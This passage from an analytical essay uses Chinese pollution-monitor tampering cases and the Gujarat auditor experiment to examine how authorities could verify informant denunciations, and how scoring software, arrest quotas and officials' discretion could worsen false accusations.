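Local officials then began interfering with the air that reached the instruments. In June 2017 a court in Xi'an jailed seven people for tampering, as Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reported. The environment ministry controlled one of the stations directly but had asked local officials to help move the equipment. The officials secretly copied the key and obtained a password, which they used to alter data.

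Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) describes a second station, where a man took two sampling devices out of the security cameras' view and stuffed them with cotton balls. Two days later the station reported about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, while readings at other sites in the same district were more than four times higher. The official in charge of monitoring in another district said his superior had pressed him "to do something" about high pollution, and that he had explained how to tamper with a device.

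*Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (Li, 2018) reports a simpler method, using a water truck to improve a station's readings. The driver lost his job, and the ministry admitted it lacked effective punishments for officials who interfered with the stations.

The largest of these cases was in Linfen, in the coal-mining province of Shanxi. According to Shine's *Shanxi city clears the air over pollution*, people interfered with the city's six monitoring stations nearly 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018. Sixteen people were convicted in May 2018. In Xi'an, a station full of cotton stood out because nearby stations gave much higher readings. Tampering with every station in a city would make such comparisons less useful, although satellites and stations in other cities could still show a difference.

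These cases don't cancel out the improvement that Greenstone and colleagues measured. Stuffing a monitor with cotton takes more effort than changing a number in an office, and it can leave physical evidence. But only discovered tampering is public, so the cases can't show how much there was.

### Why loyalty is harder to measure than dust

Pollution readings are unusually easy to check. Two good instruments in the same street should give similar readings, a satellite can provide a rough comparison without anyone's help, and dust doesn't behave differently when a monitor is switched on. No comparable instrument measures loyalty. If one man supports the rebels and his neighbour doesn't, a system that compares neighbours with each other to find false data will flag a real difference. People who fear the police also hide what they think.

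China's central government also had strong reasons to want accurate pollution data. From 2008 the US embassy in Beijing published hourly readings that typically showed dirtier air than the official ones, and people began to doubt the government's figures. In October 2011 the embassy's reading went off the scale on a day when the city called its air "slightly polluted". Wallace notes that the embassy and the city measured particles of different sizes, and that the government had moved its monitoring sites to suburbs with cleaner air. The government later spent heavily on better data because it needed to win back public trust and find out which cities were meeting their targets.

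An authority that receives false denunciations may have less reason to correct them. To correct a wrongful arrest, it must admit a mistake, release someone who may be angry and perhaps punish an officer who met his target. If the ruler mainly wants people to be afraid, a wrongful arrest may serve that purpose anyway. Outsiders cannot easily count innocent prisoners, and relatives who protest may end up in prison too.

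An authority that does want the truth can change who checks its data and who pays for the checking. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported that dirty plants met the legal limit. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors then reported far more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution. This worked without AI, but it again depended on a second person being able to repeat the measurements.

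### If software replaces the local agent

Software could remove some of the self-interest that corrupts local reports, such as wanting a neighbour's land or exaggerating the danger to keep a position. If tips went straight to a national system, a village militia leader could not throw away those that accused his cousin. The central government could also see that one district had ten times as many accusations as its neighbours and ask why. Two analogous cases support this. In the pollution study, reports improved when local officials could no longer edit them, and the Afghan army had fewer ghost soldiers after it began to require biometric enrolment.

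But software would also remove the man who knew about the romance, and it might have no record that the accuser was in love, that two families were fighting over a well or that the "guerrilla" slogans were in the militia leader's handwriting. Local people could enter this information, but the authority would then be relying on local agents again. In San Pedro la Laguna, software that analysed the reports might well have reached the same conclusion as the army, because the agents' evidence of battles and slogans was consistent.

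Someone must also decide how suspicious a person has to look before the police act. Suppose software scores 1,000 accusations. With a cutoff of 90, it marks 40 people, 30 of them guilty. With a cutoff of 60, it marks 120 people, 45 of them guilty. A police chief who needs 100 arrests will choose the lower cutoff, although 75 of the people it marks are innocent. The software is equally good in both cases, but the quota makes the worse setting more useful to him. If engineers then train the next version on his arrests as examples of guilty people, it will learn to repeat those mistakes. This resembles the feedback loop that Farrell and colleagues describe.

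Officials also choose which alerts count. Local officials in Henan reportedly used an automated health-code system for their own purposes by turning bank depositors' codes red. An official could also ignore an alert about a friend, or put tips in an urgent category if his superiors reward quick action on urgent cases. This risk could also arise with the software that sorts ICE's tips. Automatic logs might expose such choices, but only if someone outside the office can read them and has a reason to object.

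Central control could make this worse if the central government wants false results. Under the old arrangement, a sympathetic village committee could quietly drop a case, as the people of Ermioni did. A national system that sent every accusation straight to the capital would make cases harder to drop, whether or not the accused was guilty.

An authority could test its system by planting false accusations. An interior ministry might send each district a few invented tips about volunteers from the ministry's staff, then count how many officers recommended an arrest before police visited anyone. This would measure false positives directly, at least for the kinds of lies the ministry thought to invent. It would also produce a written record of how many innocent people the police were willing to arrest, which a government that sets arrest quotas may not want.
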